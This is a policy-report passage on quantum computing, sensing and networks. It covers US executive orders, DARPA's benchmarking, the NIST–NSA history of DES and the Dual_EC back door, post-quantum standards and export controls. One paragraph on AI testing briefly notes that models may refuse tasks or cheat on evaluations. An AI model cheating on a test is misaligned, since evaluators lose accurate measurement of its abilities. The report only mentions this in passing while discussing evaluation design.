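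The falling estimates still matter, because better algorithms and error-correcting codes help whoever builds the hardware first. Elliptic-curve cryptography may become a target before RSA. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that a quantum computer with about 30,000 cat qubits could break Bitcoin's elliptic-curve cryptography in roughly an hour, though they calculated this less precisely than their RSA figure.

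A quantum computer built for chemistry could also run a small codebreaking task. The Energy Department is offering prizes for computers with 100, 150 and 200 logical qubits. Even the largest would be far too small to break RSA-2048. But Pappalardo and colleagues propose a smaller test, an attack on 512-bit Diffie–Hellman that needs 208 logical qubits. Diffie–Hellman is an old way for two computers to agree on a key, and in 2015, 8.4% of the million most popular web domains still accepted keys this short. Ordinary computers can already break them, so a successful quantum attack would create no new danger and would mainly be a warning that larger keys were next.

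### Sensors in hospitals, aircraft and the sea

Quantum sensors use the sensitivity that makes qubits hard to control. In one common type of magnetometer, a laser puts atoms into a chosen state, a magnetic field changes that state, and the light coming through the atoms reveals the change. A quantum gravity sensor drops a cloud of very cold atoms and uses laser pulses to measure how fast they fall. They fall very slightly faster over dense rock than over a tunnel.

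In 2018, British researchers published results from a wearable brain scanner. Its magnetometers sit close to the scalp and detect the tiny magnetic fields that brain activity produces, while the patient can move about. Older scanners of this kind need extreme cooling and a patient who keeps still. In 2022, a University of Birmingham team partly funded by the Ministry of Defence used a quantum gravity sensor to find a tunnel about a metre underground. Such sensors could help builders find holes before they dig and help armies find enemy tunnels.

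Aircraft can use magnetometers to navigate without satellites. Rocks in the Earth's crust create small, stable variations in the planet's magnetic field, and a computer can compare readings along a route with a map of them. Harper (2026) reports in *DIU, Honeywell Aerospace flight-test quantum sensing technology for aircraft navigation* that Honeywell Aerospace and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit tested such a system on an Embraer 170 jet flying between Seattle's Puget Sound and southern Alaska. Unlike a satellite signal, the magnetic field is very hard to jam over a whole region. But the method needs a good map, and the aircraft's own metal and electronics disturb the readings.

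Jack Hidary, head of the quantum software company SandboxAQ, told Breaking Defense (2026) that quantum sensing was "here today" for navigating when an enemy jams or fakes GPS signals. His company sells the technology, but flight tests give his claim some support. The evidence that quantum sensors can detect submarines is weaker. Laboratories are researching this use, but a submarine's magnetic field fades with roughly the cube of distance, so doubling the distance leaves about an eighth of the signal. A more sensitive instrument also picks up more noise from waves and passing ships.

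The Defense Innovation Unit expects to spend up to $200 million within a year on magnetic, electric and gravity sensors and on portable clocks. The Department of War (the Defense Department) said when it announced the programme that it wanted to borrow from mineral exploration, oil and gas surveying and medical imaging. It also said military orders could help manufacturers cut the price of civilian instruments. That seems plausible for parts such as lasers, but hospitals have less use for sensors toughened for the battlefield.

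### Networks for keys and clocks

Quantum key distribution is the best-developed use of quantum networks. The sender encodes each random bit of a key in a single particle of light, using one of two incompatible settings. The receiver also chooses a setting at random for each particle. They then compare settings publicly and keep only the bits for which their settings matched. An eavesdropper has to guess the settings, and a wrong guess disturbs the particle. Intercepting every particle this way makes about a quarter of the kept bits disagree, so the two users can detect the interception by comparing a sample of those bits.

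China opened a quantum key distribution link of about 2,000 kilometres between Beijing and Shanghai in 2017. Optical fibre absorbs too much light for a single photon to travel that far, so relay stations along the route receive the key and send it on, and users have to trust those stations. Users also need ordinary cryptography to verify each other's identity. The NSA and the NCSC advise against relying on quantum key distribution for government or military systems, and prefer post-quantum cryptography, which runs on existing equipment.

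Quantum networks could also share precise time. Power grids, phone networks and stock exchanges often take their time from navigation satellites, so jamming the satellite signals can affect them as well as ships and missiles. Accurate clocks on the ground already reduce this problem, but linking clocks through a quantum network is still mostly at the research stage. So is joining several small quantum computers into a larger one, which would be useful for chemistry and codebreaking.

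### Who controls the American programmes

President Trump signed two orders on quantum technology on 22 June 2026. One is about replacing vulnerable encryption. The other, Executive Order 14413, *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (White House, 2026), divides research and development among civilian, defence and intelligence bodies.

| Task | Who leads | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Build a quantum computer for science at an Energy Department site | President's science adviser coordinates; Energy sets the specifications | None in the order; Energy is aiming for 2028 |
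| Prepare for national security uses of quantum computing | Defense Department | December 2026 |
| Field sensors from at least three military projects | Defense Department | 30 September 2028 |
| Write five-year plans for sensors and networks | Commerce, Energy, National Science Foundation, NASA | October 2026 |
| Set up a national centre to assess quantum computers | Energy, consulting Defense and Commerce | December 2026 |
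| Report on the security implications of commercial machines | Director of National Intelligence and Defense Department | June 2027, then every year |

Civilian bodies have more authority here than over AI testing under Executive Order 14409. The Energy Department sets the specifications for the science machine and runs the centre that will measure its performance, while the Defense Department is only consulted about the centre. But the Energy Department also has a military role, because it maintains America's nuclear weapons. Its nuclear weapons agency is helping to organise workshops on quantum applications with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and an NSA research laboratory.

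The order also leaves room for military use of the science machine. Scientists should have access "to the extent possible", while agencies must explore commercial, government and national security applications. The order does not specify how to divide the machine's time among these uses. A published timetable with a minimum share for open research would stop urgent defence work from gradually taking up all the time.

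The next day, the Energy Department announced its part, the Quantum Genesis initiative, which aims to demonstrate machines with logical qubits "in the low hundreds" in 2028 and to open a shared facility for American scientists (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Initiative* (2026)). Energy Secretary Chris Wright promised error-corrected quantum computing during this administration (Nextgov/FCW's *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future* (2026)). The competition has planned funding of $215 million, but only $2.5 million comes from the 2026 budget, and Congress has yet to approve the rest.

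The department is also planning a $45 million testbed at its laboratories for comparing different kinds of machine. Tanner Crowder, who leads its quantum information work, wanted other agencies and industry to be able to use the comparison methods, according to FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race*. The order gives the national centre much the same job.

The sensor work is split more clearly by purpose. The Defense Department had 60 days to choose its three projects, while in late September civilian agencies were still drafting longer plans for manufacturing, basic science and space (MeriTalk's *Agencies Draft New Quantum Sensing, Networking Plans*). In practice the subjects overlap. The civilian National Science Foundation (NSF) lists navigation for troops and first responders, mineral detection and medical imaging as possible uses of its Project Triad,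 which will combine sensors, networks and computers.

Intelligence officials lead work on what commercial quantum computers mean for national security, including the move to post-quantum cryptography. They report annually to the president through White House officials, and the order does not require a public version of the reports. Hospitals and banks need some of the same information. A medical record can stay sensitive for a patient's whole life, and a spy who copies an encrypted record today could read it once a suitable quantum computer exists. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said spy agencies would love to decrypt messages they intercepted years ago (Network World's *Federal quantum bet grows with DARPA's $125 million PsiQuantum award*).

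The NSA also supports the industry directly. Its research laboratory and the Army launched the QuantumEAGLe programme to improve supply chains, algorithms and error correction, according to the U.S. Army's *NSA, DEVCOM Army Research Office Launch QuantumEAGLe Initiative*. Better error correction would help both chemists and codebreakers, so it is hard to infer the purpose of this work from its subject.

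### DARPA's judgement of commercial machines

DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative is assessing whether anyone can build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033, meaning one whose calculations are worth more than the machine costs. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026) states that the agency will generally measure this value in dollars. This measure suits a drug company better than an intelligence agency, because decrypted diplomatic cables have no market price.

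Companies go through three stages. In Stage A, they have about six months and up to $1 million to describe a plausible machine. Stage B takes a year and pays up to $15 million for a detailed development plan, including the prototypes that would expose its main risks. Stage C, worth up to $300 million, tests whether the company can build the machine as designed and whether it works as intended. IBM (2026) describes independent experts examining its hardware, engineering and overall design.

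By 8 October, six companies were in Stage C: Atom Computing, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum and the Australian company Diraq. They use five broad types of hardware, from trapped ions to particles of light. DARPA assesses each company separately, so all of them could succeed, or none. The agency thinks it is more likely than not that at least one will build a useful machine by 2033, partly because their designs face different obstacles.

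The programme is partly military. Asked about a machine that would be useful to the military but not to industry, DARPA replied that it was interested in both commercial and defence uses and could pay for prototypes for the Defense Department. The department also has a financial interest in some of the companies it assesses. DARPA awarded PsiQuantum $125 million in July, and in October the department announced a conditional commitment to lend the company $150 million.

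This resembles the NSA's position as both judge and customer of AI models, but more of the rules are public. DARPA may bar a firm that helps it verify machines from entering a machine of its own, and may require the firm to disclose this role when it bids for other government quantum work. Foreign companies can take part if they comply with secrecy and export rules. DARPA doesn't expect to stop companies from publishing their own data, but outsiders mainly learn which companies have advanced, while the detailed results go to other parts of the government.

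#### How this differs from testing an AI model

Governments need reliable measurements of both AI and quantum computers, because a company may exaggerate what its product can do. A quantum computer's factoring results are unusually easy to check, since anybody can multiply the factors together. Its simulation of a molecule is harder to check if no ordinary computer can repeat the calculation. AI testers have the further problem that a model may refuse a task, cheat, or perform better with different software around it.

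A thief can copy an AI model's weights but not a quantum computer, which is a room full of lasers or refrigerated circuits. Testing quantum computers is also much slower. IonQ's Stage C work runs until 2029, while GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's Zero Energy network typically took less than a day. A rival government would therefore find it much harder to turn a quantum test into a working capability quickly, and officials should have longer to react to a surprising result.

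The designs and algorithms can still spread like any other file. Pappalardo and colleagues published a detailed plan for factoring RSA-2048 that needs about 40 times fewer qubits than Gidney's, and a hostile state can read it as easily as a bank can. Publishing it openly seems the better choice because few organisations could build the machine, while everyone who uses RSA needs to know when to replace it.

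The most sensitive result of quantum testing may be the date by which a company is expected to succeed. If DARPA concluded that a company would be able to break RSA encryption in three years, the NSA would know which intercepted messages to store, and a hospital would know how quickly to replace its encryption. The government could give both the same warning, without revealing the company's trade secrets, by publishing the number of logical qubits and the error rates that independent testers had confirmed.

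### The British and European approaches

Britain puts much of its civilian and defence quantum work under one programme. The National Quantum Technologies Programme began in 2014 and brings together public research funders, the National Physical Laboratory (which develops measurement standards), the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ. In its 2023 strategy, the government promised £2.5 billion over ten years. Universities lead research hubs on subjects such as medical sensing and navigation, and the civilian National Quantum Computing Centre near Oxford gives researchers and companies access to machines. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funds and tests military applications.

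The goals ministers announced in 2023 also combine civilian and military uses. By 2030, every NHS trust should benefit from quantum sensors, and aircraft should carry quantum navigation systems. Combining these uses lets one research team serve both hospitals and the armed forces without duplicating work, but it also makes it harder to tell who a project is for.

The European Union separates civilian and military funding more formally. Its main research programme, Horizon Europe, supports only civilian applications and helps fund the Quantum Flagship, a ten-year, €1 billion effort begun in 2018. The European Defence Fund pays for military projects, including quantum sensors, and member states run their own defence programmes. A laboratory can therefore work on similar sensors under two contracts with different rules on secrecy and ownership.

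The European rule limits only the aims of the research, so the finished device can still have military uses. A sensor that an airline helped to develop would also work in a bomber. The EU's planned secure quantum network, EuroQCI, is meant to protect both government communications and infrastructure such as hospitals and power grids. Separate budgets at least let the public see how much of the research has a declared military purpose, which is harder to see in Britain's joint programme.

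## What fifty years of NIST and NSA cooperation on encryption shows

NIST sets the encryption standards for unclassified US government systems, and hospitals and banks around the world use them too. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA on these standards. The two agencies have worked together since the 1970s, so encryption is the longest-running test of whether a civilian body can safely use an intelligence agency's expertise. The NSA has improved some standards and very probably sabotaged one.

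### A strong cipher with a short key

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) began with cash machines. Coppersmith recalled in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that a bank asked IBM in the early 1970s to protect the messages between its machines and a central computer, so that a thief couldn't record the instruction to pay out money and replay it. When NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data, IBM submitted its design. The bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate the design and adopted it as DES in 1977.

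DES encrypts a message 64 bits at a time, in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key. In each round, eight tables called S-boxes replace groups of six bits with groups of four. The S-boxes are the only part of DES that simple algebra can't undo, so the cipher's security depends on them.

Differential cryptanalysis exploits patterns in these tables. The attacker has the target machine encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. The machine mixes the same key into both, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares the inputs to an S-box. Some input differences produce a particular output difference more often than chance would, and an attacker who follows such a pattern through the rounds can deduce parts of the key. IBM's designers limited these patterns by ensuring that, for any given input difference, no output difference occurred for more than eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. As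 a result, the attack needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, which makes it impractical.

IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. After talks with the NSA, it kept its design reasons secret, because publishing them would have revealed a powerful way to attack other countries' ciphers. Academic researchers rediscovered the technique around 1990. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir note that IBM's designers had kept quiet for 18 years. In the meantime, many cryptographers suspected that the cipher's unexplained tables contained a trapdoor, a hidden weakness known only to the NSA. The tables in fact strengthened the cipher against differential cryptanalysis, but outsiders had no way to tell.

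Accounts differ on how much the NSA contributed to the S-box tables. Coppersmith credits IBM's team. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the agency "indirectly assisted" with the tables and did not tamper with the design. An NSA history quoted in Azizisearch's *Data Encryption Standard*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, claims that the agency did more, working closely with IBM to strengthen them.

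The NSA's part in shortening the key is clearer. According to the same history, it wanted 48 bits instead of 64 and settled for 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key is 256 times easier to search for than a 64-bit key. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described this more mildly, finding that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough.

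Experts disagreed about how long DES's 56-bit keys would remain secure. At a workshop in 1976, government officials estimated that trying every key on their existing machines would take 17,000 years. Most participants thought that somebody could build special equipment for $10 million to $12 million and finish in six months to ten years. One predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

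Seven outside experts later examined this history for the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). One of them, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, calculated from NIST's later advice on key lengths that a 56-bit key had been adequate only until 1977, the year the bureau adopted DES. Steven Lipner of Microsoft pointed out that a key shorter than the 128 bits of IBM's earlier cipher suited the chips of the 1970s. But Edward Felten of Princeton found no technical reason to prefer 56 bits to 64, since the shorter version was no faster. NIST has no written record of why the bureau accepted the 56-bit key.

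The finished cipher therefore resisted clever attacks but not brute force, which suited the NSA because it had some of the world's most powerful computers. The cipher also protected bank transfers reasonably well for about 20 years, so the NSA's involvement both helped and harmed the standard.

### The two points in Dual_EC

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable. A computer usually collects a little physical randomness and uses an algorithm to stretch it into a long series of numbers. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys, however good the cipher is. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four such algorithms. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

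Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of equation whose solutions can be added together using a special rule. A computer can easily add P to itself s times to get a new point, sP. Finding s from P and sP is impractical for an ordinary computer when the numbers are large enough, though a big quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm.

As NIST later explained, the generator holds a secret number, s. It calculates sQ, turns the result into a number, drops some of the bits and outputs the rest. It then calculates sP and turns that into its next secret number. An observer sees most of sQ but should not be able to calculate sP from it.

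That protection fails if somebody knows how P and Q are related. Suppose the person who chose the points made P equal to 5Q, and the generator's current secret number is 7. The generator outputs most of 7Q. Multiplying 7Q by 5 gives 35Q, which equals 7P, and 7P gives the next secret number. The real multiplier would have more than 70 digits, so outsiders could not guess it, but whoever generated one point from the other would know it.

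Dropping 16 bits of the generator's output barely slows the attack, because the attacker has just 65,536 possibilities to try, and only about half of them match a point on the curve. Shumow and Ferguson tested the attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* in 2007, using a point they had made themselves. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's secret state and predict its later output.

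Shumow and Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, said they did not know whether the designer had the multiplier, and they did not accuse NIST of planting a back door. That November the security writer Bruce Schneier brought the problem to a much wider audience in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*. NIST replied to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the algorithm.

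#### Warnings that NIST set aside

NIST had heard about the problem well before 2007. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, emailed a colleague on the standards committee to ask where Q came from. The colleague replied that Q was in effect a public key for some random private key (reprinted in Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015, *Dual EC*). Another way of choosing Q would have avoided the danger, but the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and told the colleague not to discuss it publicly. The NSA later assured the committee that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

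In early 2006 academics showed that the generator's output was also slightly biased. That bias alone should have ruled it out. The obvious repair was to drop more bits from each output, which would also have made the back door impractical. The NSA said the repair was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

NIST added a method for generating other points, but products had to include the NSA's points to pass NIST's certification, and the standard advised people to use them. NIST also hesitated to change the algorithm because the Defense Department was already using it. Its use there was poor evidence of safety, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, and a back door that only the NSA can open does the department little harm.

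In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in a widely used software library. NIST removed the algorithm from its draft revision in April 2014 and published the final version without it in 2015.

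Nobody has publicly produced the multiplier, so the case against the NSA remains circumstantial, though strong. Ron Rivest of MIT, who co-invented RSA encryption and was another of the 2014 reviewers, thought the standard almost certainly had a back door.

More than 50 certified products included Dual_EC, though many may never have used it. Firewalls made by Juniper Networks, an American company, did use it, and they show how a design that lets one party hold a secret key can also help other attackers. In 2015 Juniper disclosed that someone had secretly changed the firewalls' code. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced the Q in Juniper's version of Dual_EC, apparently with one whose multiplier the intruder knew.

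### What the reviewers recommended in 2014

The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology found that NIST had been open with the reviewers and urged NIST to consider all their proposals. The committee itself recommended that NIST develop standards openly, through competitions where possible, and hire more technical staff. It said NIST could still ask the NSA for advice, but had to be able to judge that advice and "reject it when warranted".

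NIST could not judge the advice on Dual_EC because it had no expert on elliptic curves at the time, so it deferred to the NSA, which had the most. Rivest suggested that NIST, which then employed a handful of cryptographers, have a team of about 40. He also wanted NIST to ask the NSA whether it knew of problems in any other standard. If the NSA refused to answer, he wanted NIST to replace every standard the NSA had significantly shaped, except those with a security proof that outside cryptographers accepted. Preneel wanted a public record of every comment from the NSA. Ellen Richey of Visa proposed excluding contributors with a conflict of interest from final decisions about their own contributions.

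One NIST employee told the reviewers that the agency had asked, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. NIST had to guess the NSA's intentions to answer the first question, but it could have answered the second from the mathematics alone.

The law gives NIST more freedom than it has used. Under the Federal Information Security Management Act, NIST must consult other agencies, such as the NSA, to promote coordination and avoid conflicting standards, but it does not have to agree with them. The commerce secretary approves the mandatory federal standards and the president can reject or change them, but the NSA has no veto. In 2014, Representative Alan Grayson tried and failed to remove the duty to consult the NSA.

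The 1989 agreement between the two agencies came close to giving the NSA a veto. A joint working group reviewed NIST's security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved. The 2010 version removed that restriction but kept the review before publication. Felten thought an effective veto would have been inappropriate and possibly inconsistent with the law.

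NIST (2015) said it had changed its processes and investments in response to the review. It would name NSA staff as co-authors of standards they had helped write, identify any algorithm that came from the agency, and require public analysis of that algorithm before considering it. It would also publicly answer every comment from the public. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, warned that such changes were mostly not enough without more independent expertise and a different culture at NIST. His caution seems justified, because NIST's staff had explained away several clear warnings that the old rules produced.

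### The open post-quantum competition

NIST had already used a better method. In 1997 it invited cryptographers from any country to submit a replacement for DES, and after three years of public attempts to break the submissions, it chose a Belgian design, now called the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). In December 2016 it began a similar competition for post-quantum cryptography.

Teams from around the world sent in 82 proposals, of which 69 met the entry requirements. Each had to include a full description, working code, the reasons for the design and an analysis of known attacks. Anyone could then try to break the proposed schemes. NIST reduced the field to 26 candidates in 2019 and 15 in 2020, and published a report on its reasons each time.

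Some candidates failed late. In early 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, showed that a laptop could recover a key in a weekend for one version of Rainbow, a signature scheme among the seven finalists. That summer two researchers in Belgium took about an hour on a single processor core to break SIKE, an encryption scheme that NIST had just kept for further study. These attacks were good evidence that outsiders were examining the candidates closely. They also showed that a bad design can survive years of public study, so public review needs plenty of time to work.

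In August 2024 NIST published three standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for digital signatures. SLH-DSA relies on different mathematics from the other two, in case someone finds a flaw in theirs. In 2025 NIST chose another scheme, HQC, as a backup for ML-KEM. Rivest had recommended this kind of backup in 2014, comparing it to a car's emergency brake. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in December 2026 do not affect the new standards.

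#### The NSA's role and the critics

The NSA submitted none of the candidate algorithms itself. Rob Joyce, then its cybersecurity director, told Bloomberg in 2022 that the agency's mathematicians had tried to break the candidates and that there were no back doors. The NSA has since told operators of national security systems to use the strongest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

The NSA's own use of the algorithms is only modestly reassuring, since the Defense Department also used Dual_EC. The design of ML-KEM is more reassuring because the algorithm generates its main public table of numbers from a new random seed for each key, so there is no fixed value like Q that someone could choose with a secret in mind. The NSA could still know of a general weakness in the underlying mathematics, but mathematicians in other countries could find it too, which would put American secrets at risk.

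Daniel Bernstein, who co-wrote the history of Dual_EC and helped to design several competition entries, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA, arguing that NIST had not been as open about them as it had promised. In 2023 he accused NIST of overestimating the security of the smallest version of ML-KEM, then called Kyber-512, by multiplying two figures for the work an attack would take when it should have added them.

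NIST said it disagreed with Bernstein's analysis, the science was uncertain and the smallest version met its target. It recommends the middle version as the default. Outsiders will find the technical dispute hard to settle, but they can read both sides' calculations, which was impossible with the classified choice of P and Q. Bernstein's complaint about the records is stronger, because a published algorithm does not show what an intelligence agency told NIST in private. Preneel's public log of NSA comments would have resolved much of that complaint without a lawsuit.

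Critics also object to the NSA's advice on combining old and new methods. A "hybrid" connection uses both post-quantum and older encryption, so an attacker has to break both. French and German security agencies have recommended hybrids during the transition. The NSA does not require them in national security systems because, it says, it is confident in the new algorithms and hybrids add complexity. Both positions are reasonable, but the NSA's history makes its advice to remove a layer of protection harder to trust.

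### Executive Order 14412 and its deadlines

On 22 June 2026, the same day as his order on quantum research, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (The White House, 2026). It requires civilian agencies to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on encryption keys by 31 December 2030 and for digital signatures by 31 December 2031. The deadlines cover each agency's most valuable systems and those whose failure would do the most harm. They are four to five years earlier than the previous target of 2035, set in 2022 (The Hacker News, 2026).

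Encryption keys come first because spies can already store messages to decrypt later, but nobody can forge a signature until a suitable quantum computer exists.

| Task | Who is responsible | The NSA's part | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance requiring agencies to switch | White House budget office | None named | 20 September 2026 |
| Technical advice to agencies | NIST | Consulted, along with CISA | Continuing |
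| Trial switch on some of NIST's own systems | NIST | None named | Start by 19 December 2026, finish by end of 2027 |
| Faster certification of encryption products | NIST | None named | 19 December 2026 |
| Progress report on national security systems | NSA | Reports to the president | 19 December 2026, then yearly |

NIST therefore leads the change to post-quantum cryptography in civilian systems, with the NSA as an adviser, while the NSA oversees it in classified and military ones. The Defense Department has its own, broader timetable. *New Executive Orders and Government Strategy Advance US Quantum Innovation*, by Egan, Leiter and colleagues, reports that all the department's systems must support post-quantum cryptography or face retirement by the end of 2030, and must use it by the end of 2031. Civilian and military systems use algorithms from the same NIST standards, so a hidden flaw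 would hurt the Pentagon as well as civilians.

The order sets no deadline for private hospitals, banks or power companies. Federal agencies must help critical infrastructure operators plan the change, and a proposed rule would require certain government contractors to follow NIST's standards by the end of 2030. Suppliers that sell to both the government and hospitals may then offer the new encryption to all their customers.

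The State Department must also encourage other countries to adopt NIST's algorithms, working with NIST, the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence, among others. Foreign governments have reason to be wary of that group. In 2003 the American delegation objected to an entire draft international standard on random numbers and offered a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC. ISO, the international standards body, published a standard containing the algorithm in 2005. NIST could promote its new algorithms more credibly if it worked alone and pointed to the public attacks they have survived.

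### How far the lessons apply to AI tests

Open review did the most to make the NSA's involvement in post-quantum cryptography safe, because outsiders could check the algorithms without trusting the agency. Open review works for encryption because a good cipher stays secure even if an attacker knows everything except the key. But the classified AI benchmark under Executive Order 14409 would lose much of its value if the government published the questions.

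AI reviewers also have less time to find flaws. The post-quantum competition took almost eight years, and researchers needed more than four to break Rainbow. An AI review lasts at most 30 days, and the next model may arrive within months. Researchers can keep attacking ML-KEM for decades because it stays the same, but they may find a flaw in an AI test only after the tested model is obsolete.

In his 2014 report, Lipner proposed a rule that would transfer better to AI. If the NSA carries out a classified evaluation of a new encryption standard, he argued, NIST should also publish an unclassified one with consistent results. CAISI could similarly give each covered model a separate hacking test and publish the score. The two results need not match exactly, since the classified test may include methods that cannot be disclosed. But if the NSA placed a model below its threshold after that model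 had taken over every network in a public test, officials would have a specific discrepancy to explain. Comparing the results would not reveal a small change in the threshold, and CAISI would have to design its test without copying the NSA's.

Agencies can keep a record of their reasons even when they work in complete secrecy. NIST could not explain the DES key length decades later because nobody had kept the papers, and it struggled to reconstruct its decisions on Dual_EC for the same reason. The agencies behind the AI benchmark could record who proposed each task, who objected, and why they set the threshold where they did. An inspector general with the right clearance could then review the file without making it public.

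A civilian department decides on encryption and is free to reject the NSA's advice. That freedom transfers least well to AI testing, because the executive order makes the NSA the decision-maker and NIST the adviser. CAISI would also struggle to argue against an NSA decision, because it has fewer staff for all its work than Rivest wanted for cryptography alone.

With Dual_EC, NIST made the mistake of guessing at the NSA's intentions. Congress could avoid repeating it here by checking whether the rules would let any NSA director misuse the threshold unnoticed, rather than trying to predict whether the current director would misuse it.

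## How export controls separate permitted from restricted technology

For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The 56-bit keys of the DES encryption standard took 65,536 times as long to search. Netscape gave foreign users a weaker version of its web browser that used 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French student broke one in eight days. The US government dropped most of the limits in 2000. Governments now set numerical limits for quantum computers and AI chips, and some of the old problems have returned.

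### How an exporter finds out whether it needs a licence

An export control is a law requiring a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad or to certain people. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences for most dual-use items. Like CAISI, BIS is part of the Commerce Department.

An exporter first checks the control list. Each entry describes a type of product and usually sets technical limits, so one machine may be exported without a licence while a slightly better version needs one. The requirement also depends on the destination, so an item that needs a licence for China may not need one for Canada.

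The exporter then checks the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of organisations that it has reasonable cause to believe are acting, or might act, against American security or foreign policy (BIS, 2025). Even an ordinary item can need a licence if it is going to one of these organisations. "Catch-all" rules also cover unlisted items that the exporter knows are for certain purposes, such as chemical weapons. Officials can approve a licence application, refuse it or attach conditions. Under a "presumption of denial", they normally refuse it.

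A company can also export knowledge without sending anything abroad. If it shows controlled designs to a Chinese engineer at its office in California, US law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export.

These rules are hard to apply to AI. *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, explains that control lists generally cover software only if they name it or if it was "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. They cover technical information only if it is "required" to reach the controlled level of performance. A general learning algorithm would rarely be controlled, but sonar recordings that an arms company had labelled to train a torpedo might be. Published information and basic scientific research are usually exempt. People send models and data over the internet, where customs officers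 never see them, so enforcement depends on audits and digital forensics.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the turn to matching national lists

Most Western control lists draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 42 states use to coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use technology. The members, which do not include China, agree on a common list, then put it into their own laws and make their own licensing decisions.

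The members add items by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. Russia is a member, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 it has blocked many Western proposals. Like-minded governments have responded by agreeing on controls among themselves and adopting them separately. Britain, Canada, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and several others announced nearly identical controls on quantum computers, according to Nguyen (2025).

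The United States followed in September 2024. According to CIO's *New quantum computing controls seek to advance efforts by the US* (2024), Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, argued that aligned controls make it "significantly more difficult" for adversaries to develop and use these technologies. The European Union added its own "500-series" of controls, which includes quantum technology, on 15 November 2025. Britain planned to match it, according to Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*.

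Working this way is faster than waiting for Russia, but countries outside the group have no say in the rules and may not be exempt from them. In its report, CIO expected the US rule to harm efforts such as the Africa Quantum Consortium.

### The quantum thresholds and two machines

The US rule restricts quantum computers based on their number of physical qubits and the error rate of their controlled-NOT (C-NOT) operation, a two-qubit operation that flips one qubit if the other is 1. A machine with few qubits needs a licence only if it is very accurate, whereas a larger one needs a licence even if it makes more errors. The limits begin at 34 qubits, according to EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies*.

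| Physical qubits | Needs a licence if the average C-NOT error rate is |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% or lower |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% or lower |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% or lower |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% or lower |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% or lower |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% or lower |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% or lower |
| 2,000 or more | Any |

Suppose an American company wants to sell two quantum computers to a university in Brazil. The smaller has 120 qubits and an error rate of 0.08%. That is below the 0.1% limit for its size, so it needs a licence. The larger has 1,200 qubits and an error rate of 0.7%. That is above the 0.6% limit for its size, so it doesn't need a licence under this entry, even though it has ten times as many qubits.

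The result makes sense because errors accumulate. Without error correction, a program with 1,000 C-NOT operations would run without a C-NOT error about 45% of the time on the smaller machine (0.9992¹⁰⁰⁰) and less than 0.1% of the time on the larger one (0.993¹⁰⁰⁰). The larger machine would need a licence if the company reduced its error rate to 0.6%, or if the company added 800 qubits, regardless of the error rate.

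The rule counts only qubits that are fully controlled, connected and working, so it would not cover the array of 6,100 trapped atoms that nobody had yet used for computation. The published designs for breaking RSA-2048 all need more than 10,000 physical qubits, so the rule would cover such a machine long before anyone finished it. It would also cover a machine of the same size built to study catalysts.

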